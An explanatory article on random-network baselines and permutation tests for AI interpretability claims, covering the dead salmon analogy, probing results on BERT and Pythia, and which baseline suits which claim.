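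### A dead fish and a statistical test

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content. This happened because the researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If 10,000 places have no real connection with the photographs, about 500 will still pass a test with a 5% false positive rate.

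*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses "dead salmon" as a name for cases where an analysis finds an explanation in a system that has no relevant mechanism. The paper collects examples from many methods, including ones that map algorithms onto random networks, and adds its own by finding apparent signs of sentiment in a random version of BERT, a language model. A standard correction for multiple tests would remove the weak correlations in the BERT example, but it doesn't help when a random network beats guessing by a wide margin. The paper therefore proposes comparing the trained network with many random ones.

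Researchers apply the same method to the trained network and to $B$ random networks, and count how many random networks score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value, which is small when chance is a poor explanation, is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 7 of 100 random networks match the trained one, the p-value is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Twenty random networks are enough to get below the threshold if none of them matches the trained one.

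The paper tried this on three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

| What the probe predicts | Against guessing | Against random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews, from BERT | Every layer does much better | No layer is distinguishable, though later layers come closer |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Probes do well, especially in the middle layers | Only the middle layers do better |
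| Location of named places, from a small Pythia model | Even the embeddings do much better | The final layers do better |

In the third experiment, the random networks kept the trained embeddings. A probe explained about 45% of the variation in location from the embeddings alone, and about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did only slightly better than the random ones, but the random networks varied so little that the final gap was about 25 standard deviations. A result can therefore pass the test convincingly even when the layers have added little.

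### Failing for good reasons and passing for bad ones

A random network may get a high score because of real structure in its input. The "Stark" feature is really present in the network's states, so someone who only wanted to know what those states contain would have no reason to reject it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same point about parts of speech. Much of the information about them is in the embeddings and survives random layers, so a layer that fails the test may still contain it, but the failure is evidence against the claim that the layer computed it.

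A random network might also be interpretable itself. Engineers usually generate random weights with a short program and a starting number, which together describe a billion weights exactly. The random network could therefore count as far more interpretable than the trained one under a definition based on description length. This may be a reason to doubt such a definition, but it doesn't affect the test, because the first premise requires only that the random network has learned nothing.

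The more serious limitation of this test is that a measure can pass it without measuring understanding. Accuracy at predicting text distinguishes trained language models from random ones almost perfectly, but people don't understand a model just because it is accurate. The size of the weights might also distinguish them, since training can change it. Heap and colleagues preserved the mean and variance of each weight matrix to avoid such differences.

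*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls ruling out these false findings "a low bar" and gives an example of a problem that remains. A system copies its input $X$ to two units, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. One researcher says that the input reaches the output through $A$, and another says that it goes through $B$. Each account predicts every output correctly when the other unit is switched off, and neither could be shorter. Comparing the system with random ones wouldn't settle the disagreement, but an intervention would. If someone sets $A$ to 1 while $X$ is 0, the output is 1, but the account that includes only $B$ predicts 0. Setting $B$ to 1 refutes the other account in the same way, so only an account with both routes fits the results.

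### Matching the baseline to the claim

Different random baselines remove different things, so researchers need one that removes what their claim is about and keeps everything else.

| Claim | Suitable baseline |
|---|---|
| A saliency map depends on what the network learned | The same network with random weights |
| A saliency map reflects the link between images and labels | The same architecture trained on shuffled labels |
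| A probe reads grammar from the network instead of memorising words | The same probe trained on a random label for each word |
| The later layers computed a property | Trained embeddings followed by random layers |
| Training produced the features | A fully random network with weights of the same scale |
| The autoencoder learned the features | An autoencoder with fixed random parts |
| Individual neurons stand for concepts | The same internal states after a random rotation |

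The rotation mixes the neurons together without losing any information. A linear probe can undo the rotation and do equally well, so the rotated layer is a poor baseline for a claim about what a layer contains. But if the rotated neurons match concepts just as well as the originals, the original neurons represent those concepts no better than mixtures of neurons do.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how specific a baseline may need to be. Its probes predict whether an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed when researchers patch it in. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels among states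 at the same position, so a probe that beats it must distinguish successes from failures there. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.
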